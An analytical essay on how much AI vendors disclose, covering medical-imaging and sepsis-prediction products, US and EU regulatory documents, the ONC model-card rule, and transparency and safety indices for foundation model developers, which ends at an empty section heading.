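*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 AI products from 13 vendors that help doctors read medical images. All had the CE mark required to sell a medical device in the EU, and all were in class IIb, a medium-to-high risk class for devices that may influence decisions with serious consequences for a patient. The researchers used only sources publicly available in early 2023: vendors' websites, free scientific papers with a co-author from the vendor, and EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices. One assessor scored each product on 55 questions, giving 1 point for full information, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.

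The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9% of the available points, with a median of 29.1%. Vara, a breast-screening product, scored highest, and a lung product from the Chinese company SenseTime scored lowest, with 3.5 points out of 55.

| What the public could find out | Products, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Full description of the intended use | 11 |
| Results of testing in clinical settings | 10 |
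| Accuracy compared with a human expert | 8 |
| Anything about the training data | 7 |
| Any caveat about where or on whom to use it | 7 |
| Accuracy for different groups of patients, at least in part | 5 |
| Possible harm from a wrong result | 1 |
| How the vendor monitors data quality and bias | 0 |
| How outsiders could audit the software | 0 |

Most vendors explained their product's purpose, which they would need to do to sell it, but only half gave any warning about its limits. The one vendor that discussed possible harm from misdiagnosis judged it negligible. A hospital cannot use a gap shared by all 14 products to choose between them, even if it follows Grossman and assumes the worst about each gap.

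The total score also depends heavily on whether a company has published a study. Products with a scientific paper scored at least 22.7%, while the four without one scored at most 11.8%. The assessor spent at most ten minutes on each vendor's website, probably about as long as a busy buyer would, and may have missed some documents. Fehr and colleagues also caution that their scores do not measure how open the vendors are with customers or regulators, or whether the published information is correct.

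### What vendors say when asked

An earlier pilot with the same lead author helps to distinguish information that vendors merely leave unpublished from information they refuse to disclose. In *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness*, Fehr, Jaramillo-Gutierrez and colleagues (2022) invited companies to fill in a similar questionnaire, then discussed the answers with them on a call. Three tools qualified, two of which were not yet on sale. They scored 59%, 67% and 67%, roughly double the later study's median for public documents.

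This comparison is rough because the tools differed, the pilot scored 67 questions instead of 55, and companies that volunteer for a transparency survey are probably more open than most. Still, it suggests that vendors have a good deal of unpublished information that they will share. The information they did not share was missing for two main reasons.

| Tool and maker | Score | Withheld for business reasons | Unknown or unavailable to the maker |
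|---|---|---|---|
| Detects a cancer in tissue images (large German company) | 59% | Overall accuracy, types of scanner, part of what the tool predicts | When others collected the training images and how they labelled them |
| Checks the position of breathing and feeding tubes on X-rays (small Indian company) | 67% | Nothing significant | When and with what equipment others took the X-rays, and whether patients consented |
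| Detects a cancer on X-rays (small German company, already on sale) | 67% | Source code, most details of the training data, some test results | Demographic details of the patients in its tests |

The Indian company was willing to share its source code but had trained its tool on a public dataset with little documentation. Its "unknown" answers were probably honest, but they were still a reason for caution, because without demographic data the company could not check whether the tool worked equally well for different groups.

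The two German companies had the information and withheld it. Respondents said that describing their data would threaten their competitive advantage, and that they could disclose it only to get regulatory approval. This is a plausible reason for keeping a dataset secret, but a weaker one for withholding an overall accuracy figure, since a competitor cannot copy a model from its score. However, the company that withheld its accuracy figure was still validating its tool and may not have wanted to release early results.

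A hospital could not see these differences in the total scores. The researchers gave 0 points for a blank, for "not able to disclose", for "unknown" and usually for "no", so a company that admitted skipping a test usually scored the same as one that refused to say. A vendor that cares about its score therefore has little reason to admit a gap. The small German company did get half a point for some tests it said it had run, though it withheld the results.

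The calls also changed some of the answers. The Indian company had listed no caveats about using its tool on the form, but on the call its respondent advised against using it to detect one tube position, because it had performed poorly in validation, and against using it on children, because the company had not tested it on them. A hospital that relied on the form would have missed both safety warnings, even though the company was willing to give them.

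### Evidence that arrives later

Peer-reviewed papers are often the only evidence of a product's accuracy that a hospital can read before buying it. The EU requires clinical evidence for a CE mark but does not publish it. Ward writes in *Dutch team pinpoints key trends in radiology AI* that vendors must also monitor how their products perform in use but do not have to publish the results.

van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for papers on 100 AI products on sale in Europe in 2020 and found none for 64 of them. They also asked every vendor to check and complete the basic facts about its products. Vendors provided information for 74 products. Some of the others never replied or chose to withhold details, and for 15 products the researchers could not even establish the official risk class.

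Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the search for the 173 products on the market in March 2023 and found that 66% had at least one paper. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with a paper rose from 39% in 2020 to 81% in 2023. About 52 of the 85 had no paper in 2020, and about 36 of those had one within three years.

Products with no papers in 2020 were often new. Most of the original 100 had reached the market since 2018, and a study takes time to run and publish. This fits Dye's explanation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a silent seller has any results yet. Newness is a much weaker excuse for the 16 or so products that still had no paper in 2023. Another 13 of the original products had been discontinued or had disappeared from the register by then, and the reviews do not show whether these had performed badly.

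A hospital may not find its answer in published papers either. Vendors had funded or co-written more than half of the newer studies. Only about a quarter of the papers examined whether the software improved doctors' decisions or patients' health, or whether it saved money. Most of the others measured accuracy on stored images, which does not show what happens when radiologists use the software in practice.

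### What the US regulator's documents leave out

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for most AI devices it authorises. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices from 2024. Fewer than a fifth of them came with complete figures for sensitivity, the share of sick patients a device detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Only 15.5% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests.

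*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which also covers older devices, found that gaps were even more common. Summaries gave no demographic information about the study population for 95.5% of devices and no assessment of bias for 91.3%. The paper acknowledges that a summary may omit information that the company gave the FDA. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found a similar problem in Japan. None of 20 approved products came with the full demographics of the patients in tests of the software's own accuracy, and 16 came with only the number of cases.

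*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* is particularly useful because it distinguishes devices reported to have had no clinical study from devices for which this is unclear. Of 903 devices that the FDA had listed by August 2024, 505 had a reported study of clinical performance, 218 had documents stating that there had been no such study, and 180, or a fifth, had documents that did not make clear whether there had been one. The 218 are not necessarily worse products, because the FDA clears many devices for being similar to an existing one and often does not ask for a clinical study. A buyer can learn from the documents that these 218 had no study, but would have to ask the makers of the other 180.

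On some questions, vendors have almost nothing to disclose. One study states its result in its title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. If a hospital asks whether a product helps patients live longer or recover faster, even a completely open vendor will usually have to reply that nobody knows.

### A sepsis alarm that a hospital tested itself

Epic, a leading US seller of electronic health records, supplied its customers with a model that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, although Epic had published little about how well it worked. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's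 hospitals.

Epic had told customers that the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In Michigan the AUC was 0.63. Out of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis. At the alert level the researchers examined, the model flagged 181 stays, 22 of which involved sepsis, and missed the other 44 cases.

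The timing of the predictions probably explains much of the difference. When Wong and colleagues also included scores from the three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, which is within Epic's range. But doctors have much less use for a warning that arrives after the illness has started. Epic's figure could therefore have been correct and still misled a hospital that did not know how the company defined the start of sepsis.

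Epic replied that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before it switches on the alerts. It also said that customers could see the model's formula and inputs. The first point is a fair response to the number of false alarms, because a hospital can reduce them by raising the alert threshold, though it will then miss more cases. It does not explain the low AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. The second point shows that a lack of public information does not prove secrecy towards customers. But even with the formula, a hospital could not have worked out how accurate the model would be on its own patients.

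In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and it now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. In a 2023 study of the original model at nine hospitals in one US network, Lyons and colleagues found that the AUC ranged from 0.55 at the worst hospital to 0.73 at the best. This variation suggests why local data matter, since even an accurate single figure from Epic could not have predicted the model's performance at each hospital.

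Michigan could run this test because it already had the software and knew which of its past patients had developed sepsis. A hospital still choosing a product has to persuade the vendor to allow a trial on the hospital's records, or rely on results from elsewhere.

### A label for predictive tools

US regulators later required companies to provide much of the information that Epic's customers had lacked. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the federal certification programme for health record software, did so in a rule called HTI-1. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of US hospitals use certified software, according to the law firm Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

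Since January 2025, a company that supplies a predictive tool with its certified software has had to give users 31 facts about it, often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, describes what they cover:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it is meant for
- its known risks and limits
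- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performs
- how the developer will maintain and monitor it.

Radiology vendors left many of these questions unanswered in their public documents. But the rule requires companies to inform the software's users, not the public. Companies also do not have to describe tools that a hospital builds itself or buys separately, although the software must let the hospital record the same facts about those tools.

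HTI-1 (ONC, 2024) lets a company omit some information about its model if the software marks that information as not available. The company can do this for tests on outside data, results from the hospital's own patients, studies of the effect on outcomes, and the update schedule. It cannot do this for the intended use, the known risks, or results on data from the same source as the training data. A model card may therefore show a good result on the developer's own data and list results from every other hospital as "not available".

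Marking an entry "not available" is more useful to buyers than leaving it out. Milgrom's argument for scepticism works only if buyers notice that something is missing, and listeners in the dodging experiments often failed to notice. A purchasing team that sees "not available" beside outside testing knows what to ask next, but not why the information is missing. The company may never have commissioned a test, or somebody else may have done one and kept the results.

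### The end of the requirement

In December 2025, ONC proposed in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to "fully remove" the model card requirements. The proposal was part of a deregulatory rule called HTI-5, which would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. The law firm Reed Smith reported that ONC had cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

The final version, which ONC released on 26 October 2026, is milder overall. It removes 14 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). But it still abolishes the model card and a requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. Both changes take effect on 28 December 2026, so the HTI-1 requirements still apply in early December.

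ONC's reasons, as Nonalgorithmic summarises them, were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. A large majority of commenters on the model card wanted to keep it. Some argued that its real readers were the hospital committees that choose and oversee software, not doctors. This is a strong objection, because a committee may read a model card once, before a purchase that affects thousands of patients. The FDA cannot fill the gap for many of the predictive tools built into health records, because it does not review them.

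From 28 December, a hospital that wants these facts will have to ask for them and, if it has enough bargaining power, require them in its contract. If a company refuses to provide them for a tool already in use, that should look more suspicious than it would have before HTI-1. The company has had to compile most of the information since January 2025, so it can hardly claim that the information is missing or would cost too much to find. This argument will weaken as companies update their tools and release new ones that never had a model card.

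Hospitals can also keep their own records of how a tool performs. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, has a pilot programme called WISeR in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. According to Nonalgorithmic, the government sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months, over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the approval rate to 84%. The difference shows how much depended on human review, though it is not simply an error rate, because a cautious system might pass every doubtful case to a person. The vendors did not have to disclose these figures, and the public learned of them only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit.

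### Whether poor disclosure goes with poor performance

No published study appears to have shown that healthcare vendors who disclose less sell tools that work less well on patients. The radiology studies scored companies' written and spoken statements but did not test their products. The FDA studies counted facts missing from regulatory summaries. Wong and colleagues did test a product, Epic's, but one case cannot establish a pattern, and Epic had disclosed some information, though not enough.

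The closest evidence concerns recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 FDA-authorised devices and found that 60 of them accounted for 182 recalls. Recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation. This is consistent with treating non-disclosure as a warning sign, but it isn't proof. A device with no reported validation may not have been tested at all, so the lack of testing could explain the recalls even if the company hid nothing. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of performance, because hospitals are more likely to discover faults in products they use heavily, and a careful company may recall a device that others would leave on the market.

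A proper test would need several products that do the same job. Researchers would score what each vendor disclosed, run all the products on the same patients' records, and compare the two rankings. The 14 radiology products were unsuitable because their tasks ranged from tuberculosis screening to measuring the prostate, and accuracy at one task is not comparable with accuracy at another. Researchers would also need access to products whose makers did not want to take part, because a study of only willing vendors would leave out the companies whose silence it was meant to explain.

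Until somebody does such a study, a hospital has no measured likelihood ratio to apply when a vendor declines to answer.

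## Transparency indices and surveys of foundation model developers

Developers of foundation models are easier to compare than healthcare vendors because their products overlap, and two groups of researchers have asked many of them the same questions. A university team produces the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which scores developers on 100 disclosure indicators. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades their safety practices, based partly on a survey. Both groups have recorded which companies answered, and the FMTI team has also recorded some of the reasons companies gave for not answering.

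### From an answer to a point

The FMTI team comes from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes the results. The team asks about each developer's flagship model. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern what went into the model (such as data and computing power), 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern what happens after release. Each earns the developer one point or none.

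One indicator covers the amount of energy the developer used to train the final version of its model. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM multiplied 832,102 hours of chip time by 0.7 kilowatts per chip and added 30% for cooling and other overheads, which gave 757 megawatt-hours. Two members of the Stanford team independently compare each answer with a written standard and discuss any disagreement. The standard for energy requires a figure in suitable units and an explanation of the method. IBM provided both, so it received the point.

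Writer, which sells AI to businesses, also got the point. In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, it estimates that 340,000 hours of chip time used about 140 megawatt-hours, assuming only 0.4 kilowatts per chip, overheads included. IBM's assumptions would give about 309 megawatt-hours. Some of the difference may be real, because Writer used some older chips. The team awards the point for giving a figure and a method, whether or not the figure is accurate. Writer showed its working, so readers can at least question the estimate.

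A developer that rents its computers may not know how much power they used. The team therefore also gives the point to a developer that cannot get the figure from another company, such as a cloud provider, if the developer explains what information it lacks and why. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes this as part of a wider rule that requires the developer to name the party that holds the information, so a buyer knows whom to ask.

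AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, did not earn the energy point. In 2024 it had reported using between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours for an earlier model. In 2025 it wrote instead that its computing providers had sustainability and carbon-offset programmes, without giving a figure or saying that it had been unable to get one.

The rule's weakness is that a developer can arrange its business so that it does not have the information. IBM states that it does not log what customers type into its models, so it probably has little to report about how they use them. IBM may well do this to protect customers' privacy, but the public still learns nothing about use. Writer earned all five points for usage data in a year when no company gave detailed figures for how much people used its model. Writer presumably earned at least one of those points by explaining what it did not know.

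The scorers treat different kinds of non-answer very differently.

| Reply | Example | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Inability, with the missing information specified | A developer whose cloud provider will not report energy use | Yes |
| Refusal that a contract requires | IBM on what it pays one supplier of data | Yes |
| Refusal on commercial grounds | Anthropic on information it calls proprietary | No |
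| Long answer that misses the question | Writer on the purpose of each stage of training | No |
| Blank | Writer on where others could obtain its training data | No |

Writer's long answer described how it carried out each stage of training but not what each stage was for. A hurried reader might have accepted it, as listeners in the dodging experiments accepted fluent answers to the wrong question. The scorers had the question and the standard in front of them, which probably helped them notice the omission.

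Some indicators award points for what a company does and others for what it discloses, so the total score reflects both how much a company shares and how openly it answers. Writer stated plainly that it does not release its model's code and that no outsider can see its training data. Although these answers were complete, Writer earned neither point, because a company can earn them only by sharing the code or the data. IBM, however, earned a point for disclosing that members of the general public cannot apply for credits to use the models it hosts.

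### Three years of scores

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The team changed its method each time, so the rise and fall may not mean that developers became more open and then less so.

In 2023, the researchers searched public documents themselves and let companies dispute the results. In 2024, they asked companies to write their own reports, and each company published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Much of that year's improvement therefore came from asking companies for information, as the pilot survey of medical AI companies had also suggested.

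For 2025, the team introduced 55 new indicators, adapted 36 and left nine unchanged. It also raised the standard for several indicators. A developer could once earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company could therefore lose points in 2025 without revealing any less than before.

The mix of companies changed too. Nine developers received scores in both 2024 and 2025, and their average fell from about 55 to 49, a drop about a third as large as the one in the overall average. The four developers scored for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only 21.5. Among the nine, Writer gained 16 points and IBM 31, while Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18.

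Some companies became more secretive. AI21 disclosed that it trained its 2024 model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), but gave no such figure in 2025. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider but later stopped naming one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and that Google was late in releasing the documents for Gemini 2.5, which led British lawmakers to question whether Google had kept its public commitments.

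These silences stand out because the companies had answered before. Grubb thought the prospect of this awkwardness might deter sellers from disclosing good news in the first place. Some innocent explanations don't fit, since OpenAI certainly knew whose computers it was using and could have answered in two words. But its failure to name the provider is almost no evidence about whether its model is dangerous, because the name itself would have revealed almost nothing about that.

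### Who answered in 2025

In late April 2025, the FMTI team contacted 23 developers for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Seven (30%) agreed to submit reports, down from 14 (74%) in 2024. The team considered six of the others too important to leave out and scored them from public material.

| Developer | Score | Who wrote the initial report |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company |
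| Writer | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | FMTI team |
| Google | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | FMTI team |
| Meta | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | FMTI team |
| Mistral | 18 | FMTI team |
| Midjourney | 14 | FMTI team |
| xAI | 14 | FMTI team |

The other ten developers have no score. They include Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Zhipu, Stability AI, Adobe, Baidu, Cohere and the Chinese start-up 01.AI. Neither xAI nor Microsoft took part, but xAI was left with a published score of 14 while Microsoft was not penalized in the rankings. A buyer who looks only at the rankings will not notice that Microsoft is missing.

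The absence of the ten missing companies probably also raises the industry's average. The six developers that the team scored without a company report averaged 25. If all ten missing companies had scored 25, the overall average would have been 34 instead of 41.

### Reasons for not answering

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives three companies' reasons for declining, without naming them. One did not consider itself an AI developer. Another thought this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. A third said its team was too busy.

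The results cast doubt on the second reason. The four companies that the team classed as business-focused (AI21, Amazon, IBM and Writer) averaged 68 points, far above the rest. Business customers have more use for this information than consumers do, because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. IBM even uses its models' safety and governance as a selling point.

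It is more plausible that a company was too busy to answer. Answering 100 detailed questions takes time, and the team allowed four weeks, with up to two more on request. In Verrecchia's theory, that time is a disclosure cost, and a developer may gain little from a good score. But the company Writer, which lists only 22 people in its model organisation, completed the report, so the larger companies could probably have done so if they had thought it worthwhile.

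Companies that engaged also withheld individual answers. Anthropic gave the same sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators, describing the information as "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages". Amazon acknowledged that it did not publish the information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. Anthropic's 27 identical refusals probably reflect one policy, so a buyer should not count them as separate pieces of evidence.

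Google gave more specific reasons for some of its refusals, and these are easier to judge.

| What Google withheld | Its reason | How convincing it is |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | Attackers could plant harmful material in them | Plausible for a detailed list, less so for broad categories |
| Computing power and model design | Competitors and criminals could work out its methods | Plausible if Google published several such details together |
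| Environmental impact | The industry has no standard way to measure it | Weak, because the team accepts estimates |
| Total cost of the model | The figure is highly confidential business information | Plausible, though IBM and Writer gave estimates |
| Main distribution channels | Some aspects are complex to measure | Partly plausible, though Google should know its own channels |

The FMTI identifies other incentives for silence. Copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data, and a company that reports its model's risks may be easier to sue if the model later harms someone. These incentives don't fully explain the scores, because IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. The index concludes that a company's transparency depends largely on its own choices.

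Disclosure may have been an easier choice for IBM, however, because a company with a small model and carefully documented data gives away less by describing them. IBM estimates that its model cost about $10 million to build, and it does not use customers' prompts for training. The team also observes that the developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power are the most secretive.

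Asking developers about their security can lead them to disclose more, even though they often argue that describing it would help thieves. A separate study by Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their models' weights had published nothing about this by the end of 2024. After the FMTI team asked, some companies made new disclosures, and eight of the 13 scored developers now describe their measures against theft, including Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

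### Openness, effort or risk

The seven companies that submitted reports averaged 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25. A company can earn a higher score by putting more work into its replies, so a buyer cannot tell from this gap alone whether companies that refuse to answer are hiding more.

The scoring process offers good evidence that a company's score depends partly on whether it responds. The team sent draft scores to all 13 companies, including those that had not written a report, and companies corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators on average. This raised scores by an average of 9.7 points, and AI21's rose 19 points, from 47 to 66. Anthropic and DeepSeek, which had not submitted reports but responded to their drafts, averaged 39. The four companies that did neither averaged 18.

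IBM copied the format of the team's example answers in almost every reply, which suggests that it prepared carefully to be scored. This doesn't make its information less useful. Stanford's centre has partnerships with both IBM and Google. The team states that these had no effect on the scoring, and readers can check IBM's published answers.

A low score can also reflect a limited search, since "not disclosed" can mean that nobody found the relevant web page. For the six companies without their own reports, the team compared its findings with those of an AI agent using the same kinds of sources. The agent found additional information for an average of 13 indicators per company, and the team found information that the agent had missed for an average of eight. The team combined the two sets of findings, but both searches may have overlooked other material.

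To separate openness from the effort of writing a report, the team looked at six indicators that a company can meet only by making something public, such as its model's weights or terms of use. Writing a report should make little difference to these. Companies that submitted reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. All 13 companies scored on the same two indicators, so the groups differed only on the other four, where they averaged 2.6 and 1.5. Companies that submit reports do seem to be more open in general, although four indicators and 13 companies provide limited evidence.

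Even this pattern depends heavily on IBM, Writer and AI21. The other four companies that wrote reports (Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged 36.5, well below the 46 that Anthropic scored without writing one. OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic did not, for its programme that pays people to report flaws and its policy on deleting users' data. Whether a company submitted a report was therefore a misleading sign of which of these two was more open.

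The total score is an even poorer guide to risk. Only five indicators cover a model's risks, and another five cover the measures built into it to reduce them. OpenAI earned seven of these ten points and Writer earned four, yet Writer's total was more than twice OpenAI's. A hospital or bank worried about dangerous behaviour should therefore look at the scores for those ten indicators and ignore most of the rest.

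A developer can also earn these points whatever its test results are. IBM published scores for its model's resistance to requests involving violence, deception and other harms, and it would have earned the same point if the scores had been terrible. A developer earns the point for one indicator by publishing its model's weights. This helps independent researchers, but it also lets criminals remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

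Low scores might still correlate with greater risk even if developers are not trying to hide risks. The most capable models tend to be the most valuable to competitors, so developers have more reason to keep quiet about them. These models may also be the most useful to someone planning a cyberattack. A buyer who found that secretive developers had more dangerous models would have to check whether those models were more dangerous because they were more capable.

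### Grades and survey replies in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute asks more directly about safety. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine developers in six areas, using public documents and the developers' survey replies. The institute averaged the grades on the scale US universities use, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Developer | Answered survey, December 2025 | Grade, December 2025 | Answered survey, July 2026 | Grade and score, July 2026 |
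|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | Yes | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | Yes | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | Yes | C (2.01) |
| Meta | No | D | Yes | D+ (1.32) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | D | Yes | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba | No | D- | No | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Yes | D | No | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | D | No | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not included | None | No | F (0.33) |

The five companies that answered the survey in 2026 averaged 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the four that did not. Every company that answered scored higher than every company that did not, though Zhipu, which answered, scored only 0.01 points higher than Alibaba, which did not.

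Answering the survey is itself one of the index's 37 indicators, which could create part of the gap. The direct effect should be small, because survey participation is one of ten indicators in one of the six areas. The experts choose how much weight to give each indicator, but with equal weights, moving from the lowest to the highest mark on participation would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score, compared with a gap of 1.25 between the two groups.

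Replies can help a company more when they give the experts evidence they would not otherwise have. For example, the survey has 16 questions about whistleblowing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a full whistleblowing policy, but the experts could also consider details that other companies gave in their replies. A company that did not reply would get no credit for an equally good unpublished policy.

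xAI's experience suggests how this can work. In July 2025 it had told the institute that it had two technical safety teams with four people between them. It did not reply in 2026, and the institute then reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". That may be an accurate judgement, since four people is very few for a leading developer. But readers cannot tell whether xAI had disbanded the teams, expanded them or left them as they were.

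Changes in grades since December track whether companies answered the survey less consistently than the average grades do. Meta began answering and its grade rose, while xAI stopped answering and its grade fell. But grades also fell for OpenAI and Zhipu, which answered both times, and for DeepSeek, which never answered. The Future of Life Institute also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, so the two sets of grades are not fully comparable.

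Some of the changes may also be tiny. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute calls it a C+ elsewhere in the same document. Meta's rise from a D to a D+ could be only a few hundredths of a point. xAI fell by at least 0.35, about five times as much as survey participation alone would change a score. The experts had other reasons to mark it down, including gaps in its tests for dangerous abilities and reports that people had used its chatbot to make sexual images of minors.

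An honest answer can even attract criticism. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing fitted in with its own use of a new model, saying that the testing was "only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks before such use. The advice is sensible, but other companies may also use new models internally before outside testing is complete, and have avoided criticism by not mentioning it. OpenAI still received a C+ for risk assessment, level with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so its candour does not seem to have done it much harm.

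Zhipu and Alibaba show a similar problem at the bottom of the table. Zhipu answered "no" to the survey question about outside testing in 2026, while Alibaba didn't answer, and both received an F for risk assessment. The experts were grading what the companies did, so they didn't have to reward Zhipu's honesty. But a company that expects the same grade either way has little reason to admit that it ran no outside tests, as with the medical AI companies that skipped a test.

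The experts disagreed about how to interpret missing information. Some found little to evaluate about governance at DeepSeek, Mistral and Zhipu, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies received an F, although the lack of reports could mean that employees had no complaints or were afraid to make them.

The Future of Life Institute finds it "difficult to distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation", so a well-run company that publishes very little may have received a failing grade.

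The Safety Index and the FMTI rank the eight developers they have in common in a fairly similar order. The correlation between the two rankings is about 0.79, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship. Both indices are based mainly on what companies disclose, so a secretive company is likely to do badly in both, and the correlation does not prove that transparent developers are safer. Only one of the Safety Index's six areas, Current Harms, includes scores from tests of the models. IBM, by far the most transparent company in the FMTI, does not appear in the Safety Index.

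### The same companies answer some questioners and not others

Around mid-2025, seven developers received both the FMTI team's request and the Future of Life Institute's survey. If companies refused because of something fixed, such as a dangerous model or a culture of secrecy, the same companies should have refused both times.

| | Answered the Future of Life Institute | Did not answer the Future of Life Institute |
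|---|---|---|
| Submitted a report to the FMTI team | OpenAI | Google, Meta |
| Did not submit a report to the FMTI team | xAI, Zhipu | Anthropic, DeepSeek |

Four of the seven companies answered one request but not the other. Only one of the three that submitted an FMTI report also answered the institute, compared with two of the four that did not submit one. Seven is too few to measure a relationship, but a buyer who knew how a company had treated one request could not have predicted how it would treat the other.

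The topics of the questions may explain part of this. Many FMTI indicators are about training data and computing power, and disclosing these could help competitors or people suing over copyright. The institute's survey is mostly about whistleblowing, testing and safety teams, which a company can discuss without revealing how it built its model. The FMTI team also asks for 100 answers and the institute for 35, so replying to the FMTI team takes more work.

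A company may also decline to answer because of who is asking. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI policy, and one of the indicators it uses to grade companies is whether they have endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A developer that opposes such a ban might not want to help the institute with its grading, and silence for that political reason would be weak evidence about the developer's model.

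Anthropic is the clearest example of why a single refusal is unreliable evidence. It submitted a report to the FMTI team in 2024 but not in 2025, and it ignored the institute's survey in July 2025. However, it commented extensively on its draft FMTI score, answered the institute's next two surveys, and received the highest overall grade in July 2026. A buyer who had seen only the two non-answers might have concluded that Anthropic had become secretive.

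Zhipu never replied to the FMTI team, but it has answered all three of the institute's recent surveys. A buyer who knew only about this silence could have suspected almost any problem. Zhipu's "no" on outside testing in 2026 gave the buyer a specific weakness to ask about.

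## Whether less open developers have less safe models

To find out whether companies that disclose less have less safe models, researchers would need to measure openness first and safety later, which has not yet been done for healthcare vendors. They would ask every developer the same questions and record which ones answered. Outsiders who had not seen the replies would then run the same safety tests on every model and count serious incidents over the next year or two.

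No published study appears to test whether less open AI developers have less safe models. The closest is *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which compares ten models on seven measures, including resistance to repeated attacks, privacy and transparency. But its overall safety score combines how models behave with what their developers disclose, so a developer that discloses less scores lower even if its model behaves just as safely. Also, 13 of the study's 70 figures are estimates.

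One obstacle is that there are too few developers. In the hypothetical market where 60% of risky developers and 30% of safe ones refused to answer, a researcher would need about 40 developers of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The FMTI team found only 23 to contact. Researchers could count models instead, since most developers release several a year, but one company's models share the same staff, methods and disclosure habits.

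Some groups of developers disclose too little to allow much comparison. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked for safety results for 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found them for 31. Only nine of those had results by launch day. The developers may have tested other models privately. If a fifth of the 857 models were unsafe, and all the unsafe ones were among the 826 without published results, a missing result would still raise the probability that a model was unsafe only from 20% to about 21%.

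### Survey replies and safety grades

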